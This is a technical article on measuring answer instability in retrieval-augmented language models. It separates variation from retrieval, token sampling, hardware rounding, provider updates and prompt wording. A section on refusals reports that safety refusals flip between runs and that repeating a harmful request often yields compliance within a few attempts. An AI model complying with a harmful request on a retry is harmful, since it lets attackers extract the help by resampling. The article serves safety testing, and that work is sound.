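Someone with access to the system's internals can separate the effects of retrieval and generation by replaying retrieval snapshots. Suppose the hospital runs its search for the fasting question ten times, saves the ten snapshots, and generates five answers from each. Disagreement between answers from the same snapshot must come from generation, while disagreement between answers from different snapshots also includes the effect of retrieval. If answers disagree 5% of the time within a snapshot and 20% of the time across snapshots, changes in retrieval add 15 percentage points.

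Chen and Koudas came close to measuring the variation that comes from retrieval. They asked models to rank products for the same question repeatedly, using fixed product descriptions, a live web search or only the model's memory. They measured agreement between the repeated rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Evidence | ChatGPT's model | Gemini's model |
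|---|---|---|
| Fixed descriptions | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Live web search | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Memory only | 0.51 | 0.82 |

A tau of 0.75 means that 12.5% of the product pairs changed places between two rankings, and 0.56 means that 22% did. So almost twice as many pairs changed places with live search for ChatGPT's model, and slightly more than twice as many for Gemini's. But the difference reflects more than retrieval. Instead of saving search results, Chen and Koudas had another model write the fixed descriptions from the companies' own pages, all with the same seven fields, which may have made the products easier to rank consistently.

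Rankings agreed more when two live searches shared more sources. For ChatGPT's model, an increase of 0.1 in source overlap went with an increase of about 0.13 in tau, the measure of ranking agreement (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). For Gemini's model, the increase was only about 0.03. The share of instability that comes from retrieval may therefore differ considerably between products.

Retrieval can also make answers more stable. For little-known software vendors, repeated rankings from memory agreed with each other with a tau of 0.36, and live search raised this to 0.59. When the model knows little about a subject, web pages may give it more consistent material than its memory does, even if the search results change.

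Replaying a snapshot does not remove all variation. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) describes a test in which a language model ranked items in response to 100 saved requests, which the researchers sent again, byte-for-byte identical, a day later. The model returned the same ranking for 78 requests and the same top item for 95. Most of the changes were small, as 98.6% of all item pairs kept their order.

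The researchers first called these changes "overnight drift". They then repeated the requests several times within each day. Full agreement was about as common between days (0.800) as within one day (0.805), so a day's delay made no measurable difference.

Snapshots are harder to use when the language model searches several times. ChatGPT's model, for example, often searches again for companies it found in its first results. On a replay, it may write a different second query, for which the tester has no saved result. The tester can still replay the final step from everything the model had retrieved by then, but differences between searches then count as variation from retrieval, even though a language model chose the searches.

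### Minutes, days and weeks

Runs weeks apart may differ because of drift, a lasting change in the model, the documents or the web, as well as ordinary variation between runs. Repeating the query within minutes largely excludes drift. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues collected the 50 runs of a typical combination in three to seven minutes, and answers further apart in time were no less similar. Nearly all of the variation they found was therefore present within minutes.

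Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, repeated 200 queries about running gear every ten minutes for about four hours. The most cited website's share of Gemini's citations varied between 5.3 and 7.7%. Sielinski also compared the text of the cited pages between samples and found that most had not changed, so the engine must have been choosing differently among them.

Waiting a day before asking again seems to add little to this variation. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) asked four AI search engines German-language questions on four topics. The table gives the average Jaccard index of the cited sources.

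| Topic | Runs within 24 hours | Consecutive days |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer electronics | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Real estate | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Sporting goods | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Telecommunications | 0.43 | 0.42 |

Sources change about as much between runs on the same day (left-hand column) as between runs on different days (right-hand column). The right-hand column by itself is therefore not evidence that well over half of the sources change every day. The comparison is imperfect because the two collections took place in different weeks and the same-day figures leave out answers without citations.

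Drift becomes clear over several weeks. Chen and Koudas also collected answers to the 651 questions every day for 90 days and counted how often each page was cited. They divided the period into two-week windows and calculated how much of the difference in citations between pages of the same website was common to two windows. Within one window, 63 to 67% was repeatable. Two weeks later, the common share was 40% for ChatGPT, 47% for Gemini and 22% for Perplexity. After ten weeks, it had fallen to 14%, 29% and zero. Perplexity's figures are based on few citations because it cited nothing in 96% of its answers.

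The searches seem to have changed over time. After the 90-day collection ended, Chen and Koudas recorded which pages ChatGPT's model retrieved for the same questions. These records explained 42% of the differences in citations for the last days of the collection but only 14% for the first two weeks.

Judgments can drift as well as citations, though a change in citations does not necessarily change the answer. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots score the same items repeatedly. Scores of presidential actions differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. After 25 days, the average difference for four of the chatbot settings was between 0.46 and 0.62 points. Possible reasons include web search, model updates, and changes in how the company routes requests.

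To measure answer instability, a tester should keep the repeated runs close together, before the facts behind the answer can change. Measuring drift requires several runs on each date, because with only one, the tester cannot distinguish a lasting change from the variation between runs that already existed on the first day.

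## Variation that comes from generating the answer

When a tester replays a retrieval snapshot, much of the remaining variation comes from the random choice of tokens. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness, but rounding errors in the arithmetic or an update by the company that runs the model can still change the answer.

### From scores to probabilities

The software turns the model's token scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax:

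probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ the sum of exp(zⱼ / T) over all tokens j

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature. Suppose the hospital's system has begun its reply to the fasting question with "Patients should stop eating", and only two tokens could plausibly come next. "Six", as in "six hours before the operation", has a score of 2, and "at", as in "at midnight", has a score of 1.

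| Temperature | "six" | "at" | Chance that two runs differ here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 21% |

The gap between the scores matters at least as much as the temperature. If "six" had a score of 6 instead of 2, two runs at temperature 1 would differ at this step only 1.3% of the time.

The model then computes the next scores from text that includes the chosen token. After "at", it will almost certainly write "midnight", and it may then write that water is forbidden too. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that the consequences are larger in systems that act on their own output. In their example, a few different tokens make a customer-support agent escalate a complaint instead of looking up the order. In agentic RAG, the changed token may be in the next search query.

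### Rounding and batches

The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead. The same input should then always give the same output, but it often doesn't, because computers store a limited number of digits and so the result of a long addition depends on the order in which the numbers are added.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

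*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows that the result for one row of a matrix can depend on how many other rows are computed with it. A row computed alone gave a different result from the same row computed with 2,047 others. But repeating the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result each time. The post concludes that variation in language models is mostly not explained by parallel processing, in which the processor's cores finish in an unpredictable order and so add numbers in an unpredictable order, although many accounts give this explanation.

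The number of rows matters because servers process many users' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core can compute a whole sum by itself, but when it is small, the software may split a sum among several cores to keep them busy. Combining the parts then changes the order of the additions. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, so a nurse who asks the same question at a busy hour and at a quiet one may get slightly different scores. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation for SGLang, a program for running language models on servers.

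Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The 992 must have diverged from each other later, because the other eight can account for at most eight of the 80 versions. When the lab used software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

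Besides batching, answers from a commercial service can vary because requests are routed to different types of hardware, according to *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a study of medical records.

### Near-ties between tokens

A tiny change in the scores matters only if two tokens have almost equal scores. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show where two answers to the same question diverged. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" was ahead, 46.65% to 46.64%.

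Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close the top two tokens' scores must be for batching to change which one is chosen. They had a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, make 32,640 next-token choices, first without batching and then in a batch of 32. The top token changed in 62 cases, and in all of them the two highest scores had been less than 0.05 apart. A gap of 0.05 corresponds to probabilities of about 51% and 49% if all other tokens have negligible probability. Repeating the choices without batching changed none of them. In a comparison of number formats on one processor, batching changed 320 choices in the 16-bit format BF16, 45 in FP16, which is also 16-bit but keeps more digits, and none in the 32-bit format.

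Even rare changes add up over a whole answer. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also gave a version of the model 256 school mathematics problems, and batching changed the text of 53.8% of the answers. The answers averaged 119 tokens, and only about 0.65% of the tokens had flipped. If those flips were scattered at random, they would change about 54% of the answers, almost exactly the observed share. At the same rate, a 1,000-token answer would stay unchanged less than 1% of the time.

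A tester can also miss the problem by happening to choose the wrong prompt length. For texts of 512 tokens, batching left the gap between the top two scores unchanged at every step. For texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap at more than half the steps, but a batch of 32 never changed it. These lengths apply to one model on one processor, but the results suggest that a test with snapshots of a single length could show perfect repeatability even if slightly shorter prompts would not.

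In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how token probabilities varied across repeated runs, using four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of processor, with 50 runs for each configuration. Probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly varied. The scores that the softmax converts into probabilities varied by similar amounts across the whole range, so the softmax must cause the difference. If the score of a token with probability p shifts by a small amount d, then at temperature 1 its probability shifts by about p(1 − p)d. That is 0.25d for a probability of 0.5 but only 0.01d for 0.99.

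The pattern was much the same for all four models and all four processors. Fu and colleagues therefore suggest that a tester could estimate a model's sensitivity from a single run by checking how many of its tokens had middling probabilities. This would avoid many repeat runs, but it would not show which of those tokens affect the meaning.

Fu and colleagues also expect rounding to have a substantial effect when the temperature is above zero. Rounding can change which token a given random seed selects, but it should add little to the disagreement between runs without a fixed seed. If it moves a token's probability from 50% to 55% in one of two such runs, the runs still choose different tokens half the time.

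Findings differ on how batch size affects variation. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no difference between batches of 2 and 64. A tester therefore can't assume that answers will vary less when the server is handling few requests.

### Measurements at temperature zero

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, ten times on each of eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. On some sets, accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs on 99.6% of the questions about following directions but on only 50% of those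 in college mathematics. It did not write identical text in all ten runs for any mathematics question. Longer outputs tended to be less stable. Results were fully repeatable when Atil and colleagues ran the smaller Llama 3 model on their own processors, without the usual techniques for speeding up a server.

The models in that study are long out of date. Yuan and colleagues tested four newer models, including reasoning models, at temperature zero in 12 configurations, which combined two types of processor, either two or four processors, and three batch sizes. For one reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on a set of 30 competition problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the configurations in BF16, but did not vary with 32-bit arithmetic. The two models that answered without long reasoning had standard deviations of about 2 points in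 BF16.

On a larger set of 500 mathematics problems, more than 90% of the reasoning model's answers diverged at some point in BF16, against 2.2% in the 32-bit format. The standard deviation of its accuracy was only about one point, which implies, by the formula used above for the myeloma study, that roughly 11% of the verdicts changed between two configurations. Most of the diverging answers must therefore have reached the same verdict despite the differences in their text.

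### Newer models

Temperature is a less useful control for newer models. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 family does not support the setting, but that a request that sets it through an intermediary service returns no error. According to DeepSeek's documentation, its reasoning model accepts the setting and ignores it. A tester may therefore believe that the temperature is zero when it isn't.

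*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) may contain an example of this variation. The study ran four models five times on each of 20 questions and counted the different sequences of actions each model took per question.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
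| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.3 |

GPT-5's figures barely changed, as one would expect if the setting had no effect. Gemini 3 Pro took the same actions in over 99% of runs, even with the setting at 0.7, until the researchers changed a second setting that limits the choice to the more probable tokens. Accuracy stayed within two percentage points for every model, so it did not reflect these differences.

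Short answers from newer models can be fairly stable. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), GPT-5 gave the same answer in all three runs to 93.6% of 203 logic problems. When it had to translate each problem into formal logic and solve the translation, the figure fell to 71.9%. The translations differed between runs. One turned "someone" into a statement about at least one person, and another into a statement about everyone. A RAG system that summarizes its passages before answering has a similar intermediate step, and may well lose stability in the same way.

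Open-ended answers vary far more. The customer-feedback study *Same Feedback, Different Answer* put the same 1,000 comments in the prompt every time. It asked Claude Opus 4.8 for the main complaints, requests and reasons for feedback, running each question ten times. On average, 76.5% of the themes in one run had no match in another run of the same question, so two lists of five themes would share little more than one. The software matched themes by how similar their names were, so it may have missed some matches where the same theme was worded differently.

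Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, reach a much more favourable conclusion. They asked both models each of 15 questions about bird flu 30 times at temperature 1 and found average similarities in meaning of 0.93 to 0.97. On their scale, two texts with a cosine similarity of zero would score 0.5, so 0.93 corresponds to a cosine of 0.86. Like other similarity scores, this one barely changes when a number is different or a "not" is missing. The models therefore probably did not often change the subject or general direction of their advice, but the scores are weak evidence that the details stayed the same.

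### Refusals that change between runs

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and safety tests usually send each request once. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model graded each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The grade changed at least once for 18 to 28% of the requests, depending on the model.

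Part of this change comes from comparing different temperatures. Across the five seeds, the grade changed for 5 to 12% of requests at temperature 0 and 13 to 24% at temperature 1. Another part comes from distinguishing refusals from partial help, since counting partial help as a refusal lowers the average over all 20 runs from 25% to 11%.

The grader also adds some variation. For one model, Qwen 2.5, the grade changed for 81 requests at temperature zero. In at least nine of these cases, the five responses were identical character for character, so the change must have come from the grader.

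The instability was concentrated in certain subjects. Fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed for 89% of the requests involving copyrighted material, about a fifth of those about hacking or misinformation, and none of those about self-harm. Larsen suggests that models are less consistent when it is unclear what counts as harmful.

Larger models may answer more consistently. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models each multiple-choice question ten times. The smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the same answer at least nine times on 79% of the questions at a temperature of 0.3 and on 50% at a temperature of 1. The larger Llama 3.3 70B did so on 98% and 94% at the same temperatures. These were ordinary knowledge questions, however, and a large model's answers could still vary on a request near the limit of what it should refuse.

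### Asking each question once

For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen checked how often a single response matched the most common grade across five responses to the same request. It matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Both figures are somewhat too high because the single response was one of the five.

A test that asks each question once can give a good estimate of the average refusal rate, since chance failures and chance refusals largely cancel out over hundreds of requests, but it cannot show which requests the model reliably refuses. If a model complies with a request on 10% of runs, a single test will record a refusal nine times out of ten. Someone who tries the request ten times has a 65% chance of getting help at least once.

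For this reason, the most common response is also the wrong standard for judging how a model handles a dangerous request. Larsen found 454 combinations of request and model in which the model complied in at least one of 20 runs. For half of these, an attacker would need two attempts or fewer on average. Even 20 refusals do not establish that a combination is safe, because a model with a 5% chance of complying on each run would refuse all 20 times in 36% of such tests.

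Larsen recommends a single response per request when testing at temperature zero. This is reasonable if the product also runs at temperature zero, but if it runs at a higher temperature, the test may hide variation that users see. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model has a 60% chance of starting a refusal and a 40% chance of starting a helpful answer. Two users in five may then get help, but at temperature zero the model will refuse nearly every time. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing the cultural values of language models, quotes a similar warning that a lower temperature can replace random variation with a systematic error. In its true-or-false example, lowering the temperature from 1 to zero moved the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4 and tripled the variance. A safety test should use the product's settings, even if this makes the results less repeatable.

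### Changes made by the provider

The company that runs a model can replace it, change its number format or move it to other hardware without telling users. Hydari and Iqbal treat such changes as separate from the random choice of tokens, and fixing the random seed does not prevent them. In a test, they can look just like random variation. Suppose a provider sends 30% of requests to a new version of a model. The nurse always gets "six hours" from the old version and "midnight" from the new one. Although each version is stable, two runs will disagree 42% of the time.

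A model change can spoil a comparison even when researchers know about it. The physics study *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro at a temperature of 0.7. The researchers then wanted to repeat the test at 1.0, but Google had withdrawn the model on 9 March 2026, so they used its successor. Any difference between the two sets of results could come from the temperature or from the new model. The researchers knew this because the model's name had changed. If Google had updated the model without notice, they would probably have attributed the whole difference to the temperature.

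Testers can limit the effect of model updates on their results by recording the time and reported model version of every run, and by alternating between the conditions they want to compare. If they run all the tests at one temperature on Monday and all the tests at another on Tuesday, an update on Monday night will look like an effect of temperature. If they alternate, the update will affect both conditions about equally.

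## Variation that comes from the wording of the prompt

Repeating a prompt word for word cannot show whether the answer depends on the wording. For example, a nurse might ask the hospital's system ten times how long before surgery adults must stop eating, and get "six hours" every time. A colleague who types "an operation" instead of "surgery" might get "from midnight" all ten times. Each query gives the same answer whenever it is repeated, yet the two nurses get different advice.

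How often repeated runs disagree can also depend on the wording. If the system answers "six hours" on 99% of runs with the first wording, two runs disagree about 2% of the time. If it answers "six hours" on only 60% of runs with a second wording, and "midnight" on the rest, two runs disagree 48% of the time. A tester who tried only one wording could report either figure as the system's instability.

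### The question, the template and the order of passages

Three parts of a RAG prompt can change while the user still wants to know the same thing. The first is the question, which users phrase differently. The second is the developer's template, the text around the question, which changes whenever someone edits the instructions or the worked examples. The third is the order of the retrieved passages, which depends on the search. A developer can keep the template the same but can't control what users type, so it makes sense to test the two separately.

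Changing only the template can alter many answers. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, gave language models multiple-choice medical questions with the answer options listed in 20 orders. The software took the option the model gave the highest probability, so chance played no part. Llama 2 13B Chat averaged 34.8% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points across the orders, but its choice changed at least once on 60.5% of the questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct was about as accurate (34.6%) and changed its choice on 31.0%.

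The order of the retrieved passages can change the answer even when the prompt is short. Five passages can be arranged in 120 ways, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-RAG*, found that the answers of small Llama and Qwen models varied substantially between arrangements. This happened even when the passage with the correct answer always came first and the five passages totaled fewer than 1,000 tokens. *Rank4Gen* (2026) also reports large differences in performance between orders when every passage is relevant. Replaying a retrieval snapshot keeps the order fixed, so it doesn't measure this variation, just as repeating the same query doesn't measure the effect of phrasing.

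### Following a new phrasing through the system

A rephrased question can affect both retrieval and generation. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), which also introduces a training method called Con-RAG, sets out a framework for measuring both effects. It uses five paraphrases of each question, which form ten pairs, and takes three measurements:

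1. Retriever consistency. The system searches with each paraphrase, and the tester averages the Jaccard index of the retrieved passages over all pairs.
2. Generator consistency. Every paraphrase goes to the language model with the same passages, those retrieved for the original question. A second language model judges whether each pair of answers gives the same information.
3. End-to-end consistency. Each paraphrase retrieves its own passages, and the second model compares the answers in the same way.

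The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B with five passages per question. The two answer scores are converted to pairwise disagreement rates. The model always took the most probable token, so nearly all the disagreement should come from the wording. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) isolates the effect of paraphrasing in the same way.

| Question set | Passage overlap (Jaccard) | Disagreement, same passages | Disagreement, own passages |
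|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.33 | 11.5% | 22.2% |
| HotpotQA | 0.46 | 28.1% | 37.5% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.52 | 23.6% | 34.5% |
| MuSiQue | 0.37 | 30.3% | 51.8% |
| ELI5 | 0.27 | 25.8% | 37.2% |
| Natural Questions | 0.39 | 31.8% | 46.8% |

Letting each paraphrase retrieve its own passages adds 9 to 22 percentage points of disagreement. On all six sets, however, more than half of the disagreement occurs even when the passages are the same. Part of this may come from the judging model, because wrongly treating equivalent answers as different raises the figures in both columns.

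Comparing questions by passage overlap in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, gives better evidence that retrieval causes the rest. For questions whose paraphrases retrieved mostly different passages (a Jaccard index below 0.2), disagreement was 58.5% when each paraphrase used its own passages and 33.0% when all used the same ones. For questions with an index above 0.5, the figures were 35.1% and 30.8%. With identical passages, the two groups differed by only about two points, but the gap should have been much larger if the first group's questions were just harder.

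Average accuracy barely reflected this variation. On TriviaQA, 56% of the answers to the original questions and 55% of the answers to the paraphrases matched the reference exactly, although more than a fifth of the answer pairs disagreed. The exact-match scores for the original questions are all whole percentages, which suggests that each set had about 100 questions, so accuracy differences of a few points mean little.

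### Which changes affect the search

Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, combined four search methods with three language models to make twelve RAG pipelines. They changed each question in five ways, with five versions of each kind. For example, a more formal version of "when does the cannes film festival take place" was "When is the Cannes Film Festival set to be held?" A redundant version was a long sentence that also mentioned filmmakers, actors and "the picturesque city of Cannes in France".

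The table shows the share of relevant documents that appeared in the top five results for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. BGE retrieves documents by comparing vectors, and BM25 by matching words.

| Change to the question | BGE | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 60.8% |
| More formal tone | 69.3% | 54.2% |
| Redundant information | 66.9% | 44.7% |
| Added ambiguity | 64.5% | 49.4% |
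| Typos in 10% of words | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| Typos in 25% of words | 47.8% | 41.9% |

Redundant information lowered BM25's score much more than BGE's, presumably because the extra words also match irrelevant documents. The formal versions come closest to a pure change of wording, and they lowered BGE's score by only 2.5 points. But the search may still have returned quite different documents, because one irrelevant document can replace another without affecting the score.

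Perçin and colleagues also examined whether changes in the final answer's correctness correlated with changes in retrieval or with changes in how the model answered when given only correct documents. For one pipeline (BGE with Llama 3.1 8B), the correlations on Natural Questions were 0.27 to 0.40 for retrieval and at most 0.15 for the model. On biomedical questions, typos again mattered mainly through retrieval, but for the other three changes in wording the correlations were higher for the model (0.15 to 0.35) than for retrieval (0.04 to 0.15). A developer who improved only the search might therefore fix much of the problem for general questions but little of it for biomedical ones. These correlations are only a rough guide, since even the highest, 0.40, accounts for only 16% of the variation.

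Some systems first let the language model decide whether to search, and this decision also depends on the wording. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 600 questions that people rewrote twice each. At least one of the two rewrites reversed the decision in up to 55% of cases on some question sets. One system, built on the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ, correctly answered 59.2% of the original questions in one set, but only 43.4% of the human rewrites and 45.8% of the versions with spelling errors. People rewrote only 100 questions per set, while the versions with spelling errors came from a set of 500, so the groups may not match exactly. Still, the results for human rewrites suggest that the problem is not limited to artificial typos.

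### Retrieval and prompt-dependent errors

Retrieval can correct an error for one phrasing and leave it in place for another. Ganesh and colleagues tested this on Wiki-FACTOR, where a model must choose the factually correct continuation of a Wikipedia passage. They generated ten machine paraphrases of each prompt and calculated the probability that two randomly chosen paraphrases lead to the same choice, which is 1 minus the pairwise disagreement rate. They treated the answer as independent of the prompt if this probability was at least 0.8, which means at least nine of the ten paraphrases must agree.

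In one example, a model without retrieval mostly chose a text stating that a bar owner called Tarracino had retired in 1992. With retrieval, some paraphrases of the question returned a document with the correct year, 1989, and the model's answer changed to match. Other paraphrases did not return the document, and the error remained. Agreement fell from 0.82 to 0.45, although some users would now get a better answer.

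A conference poster by Ganesh and colleagues gives percentages for all such shifts. For Llama 3 8B, they most plausibly break down as follows, as shares of all questions:

| Without retrieval | Correct with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval | Depends on the prompt with retrieval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 39.7% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 41.5% |
| Wrong | 9.0% | 18.0% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| Depends on the prompt | 14.0% | 2.2% | 9.9% | 26.1% |
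| Total | 62.7% | 20.4% | 16.9% | 100% |

"Correct" and "wrong" here mean correct or wrong regardless of how the prompt was phrased. Retrieval reduced persistent errors, meaning questions answered wrong regardless of phrasing, from 32.5% to 20.4%. It also made the answer depend on the phrasing for 7% of the questions, most of which had previously been persistent errors. On this reading, however, about 16% of the questions stopped depending on the phrasing, so fewer answers depended on it overall. Results were similar for Llama 3 8B Instruct, with persistent errors falling from 32.2% to 20.3% and 7.5% of the questions becoming dependent on the phrasing.

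The net fall in prompt dependence is less certain than the fall in errors. If the diagram's flows between the prompt-dependent group and the other two groups run in the opposite direction, prompt dependence had a net rise instead. That reading seems unlikely. Without retrieval, Llama 3 8B changed its choice at least once on 40% of the questions, and on well over half of these, exactly one paraphrase would have to have led to a different choice.

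Ganesh and colleagues attribute the new prompt dependence to the search. With Llama 3 8B, the paraphrases retrieved different documents for 70% of the questions whose answers depended on the prompt, compared with 29% of those that were always correct and 46% of those that were always wrong. On FEVER, a set of claims to verify, the figures were 94%, 89% and 91%, so the search results changed almost equally often in all three groups, and a different document often left the answer the same.

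Ganesh and colleagues did not check whether the machine-generated paraphrases kept the original meaning. Some of the apparent dependence on the prompt's wording may therefore come from correct answers to different questions.

### Choosing admissible wordings

A set of wordings is admissible if all of them request the same facts under the same constraints. A person can check two wordings by asking whether every correct answer to either one is also correct for the other. The two short Cannes questions pass this check. "What nationality was Person X?" and "What was the ethnic background of Person X?" fail, because "American" answers the first but not necessarily the second. Changing "adults" to "patients" in the fasting question would also fail if the hospital has a separate rule for infants.

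The nationality pair comes from the Con-RAG study, which used a language model to write the paraphrases. On HotpotQA, exact-match accuracy fell from 37.0% for the original questions to 27.4% for the first paraphrases. When the researchers gave the paraphrasing model the correct answer and told it to write only questions with that answer, accuracy was 36.4%. Most of the initial loss therefore seems to have come from altered meanings, although a model that knows the answer may also write easier questions. The researchers did not supply answers for ELI5 and Natural Questions, so altered meanings could account for some of the disagreement on those two datasets.

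A reliable system can look unstable if rewording a question changes its meaning. Suppose a tester words a question about adults in five ways, but one wording accidentally asks about infants. The system gives the same answer to the four questions about adults and a different answer to the one about infants. Four of the ten pairs of answers disagree, so the tester reports a disagreement rate of 40% even though every answer was right. The ambiguous questions that Perçin and colleagues used have this problem by design, because the researchers instructed the paraphrasing model to make each question "unclear to answer".

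Wordings that are nearly identical can hide variation in the answers. Suppose a hospital's current guideline says "surgery" and an outdated leaflet says "operation". Five wordings that all contain "surgery" may retrieve the guideline every time and show no disagreement. If three say "surgery" and two say "operation", six of the ten pairs of answers could disagree. Adding commas or changing "must" to "should" would increase the number of wordings without testing whether the choice between "surgery" and "operation" changes the answer.

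Testers cannot easily tell which wordings are risky by looking at them. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) compared paraphrases that made a small model fail with others that did not, and found that the two groups largely overlapped in length and grammatical complexity. It is better to collect phrasings from real users, or ask several people to write the question independently, and then remove those that change the meaning. Typos can stay if users make them, but results for prompts with typos should be reported separately because typos may have a much larger effect than a change of vocabulary.

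If a language model helps write the set of paraphrases, it should not be the model under test. *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026) treats one model's results on paraphrases with caution because that model had drafted them and might do better on questions in its own style. People should check the final set before seeing any of the system's answers, because afterwards it is easy to dismiss a wording that produced an embarrassing answer as a different question. They should also decide whether these are the only wordings of interest or a sample of what users might type, because that choice affects how to split the variance.

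## Splitting the variance with generalizability theory

Suppose a tester asks the fasting question ten times in the same words, and the hospital's system answers correctly eight times. Next week a nurse will phrase the question differently, and the system will search again. The tester needs to know how well the 80% describes what that nurse will get. Generalizability theory is a set of statistical methods for estimating how well a score from one set of conditions applies to other conditions the tester would have accepted just as readily. It splits the variance of the scores by source, which also helps a developer decide what to fix.

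The psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues N. Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser published the first article on generalizability theory in 1963, and a book followed in 1972. *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) quotes the book's description of a test score as "only one of many scores that might serve the same purpose". A different examiner or day would have produced another score, which the decision-maker would have been just as happy to use. The ideal would be the universe score, which is the average over all acceptable conditions.

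Classical test theory, the older approach, treats a score as a true value plus a single error term. Cronbach's best-known contribution to it is coefficient alpha, which measures how consistently the items of one test rank the people who take it. In notes published half a century after the alpha paper, Cronbach (2004) doubted that alpha was the best way to judge reliability and described it as a small part of the system that generalizability theory provides.

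Shavelson (1991), in *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements*, uses invented data to illustrate what generalizability theory adds. Observers time soldiers as they load, unjam and unload a revolver, on two occasions and at two test stations. The variance between soldiers, which the army wants to measure, is 14.1. Disagreement between observers about particular soldiers adds 8.75, while the choice of station adds nothing. The army should therefore use several observers and needn't worry about stations, which it couldn't have learned from a single error term.

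Tests of AI systems have mostly used the version with one error term. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran 50 questions from FRAMES, a set that requires facts from several documents, up to 64 times each. They calculated the intraclass correlation, which is the variance between questions divided by the total variance, and got 0.50 to 0.71 depending on the model. The rest of the variance is between runs of the same question. It includes changes in the search results, the generated text and the grading model's verdicts, and runs that took more than 120 seconds, which counted as wrong. A developer can't tell from the intraclass correlation which of these to fix.

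The results of Gupta and colleagues allow a similar estimate for a deployed RAG system. Their system found the correct page in 61.5% of runs, so the total variance of the hits is 0.615 × 0.385 = 0.237. Only the 18.5% of questions with mixed results contribute to the variance between runs. If the system found the correct page for each of these questions in about six runs out of ten, that variance would be 0.050. If it found the page in either one or nine runs out of ten, the variance would be 0.018. Differences between questions therefore account for 79 to 92% of the total variance.

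### A design for RAG

In generalizability theory, a facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the wording of the question. The object of measurement is what the tester wants to distinguish by its scores. Here it is the question, because the operator needs to know which questions the system usually gets wrong.

A design for RAG has three facets below the question:

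1. Wordings. The tester asks every question in every wording, so questions and wordings are crossed. This requires wordings that mean the same for all questions, such as a full sentence, a few keywords, or a question with a polite introduction.
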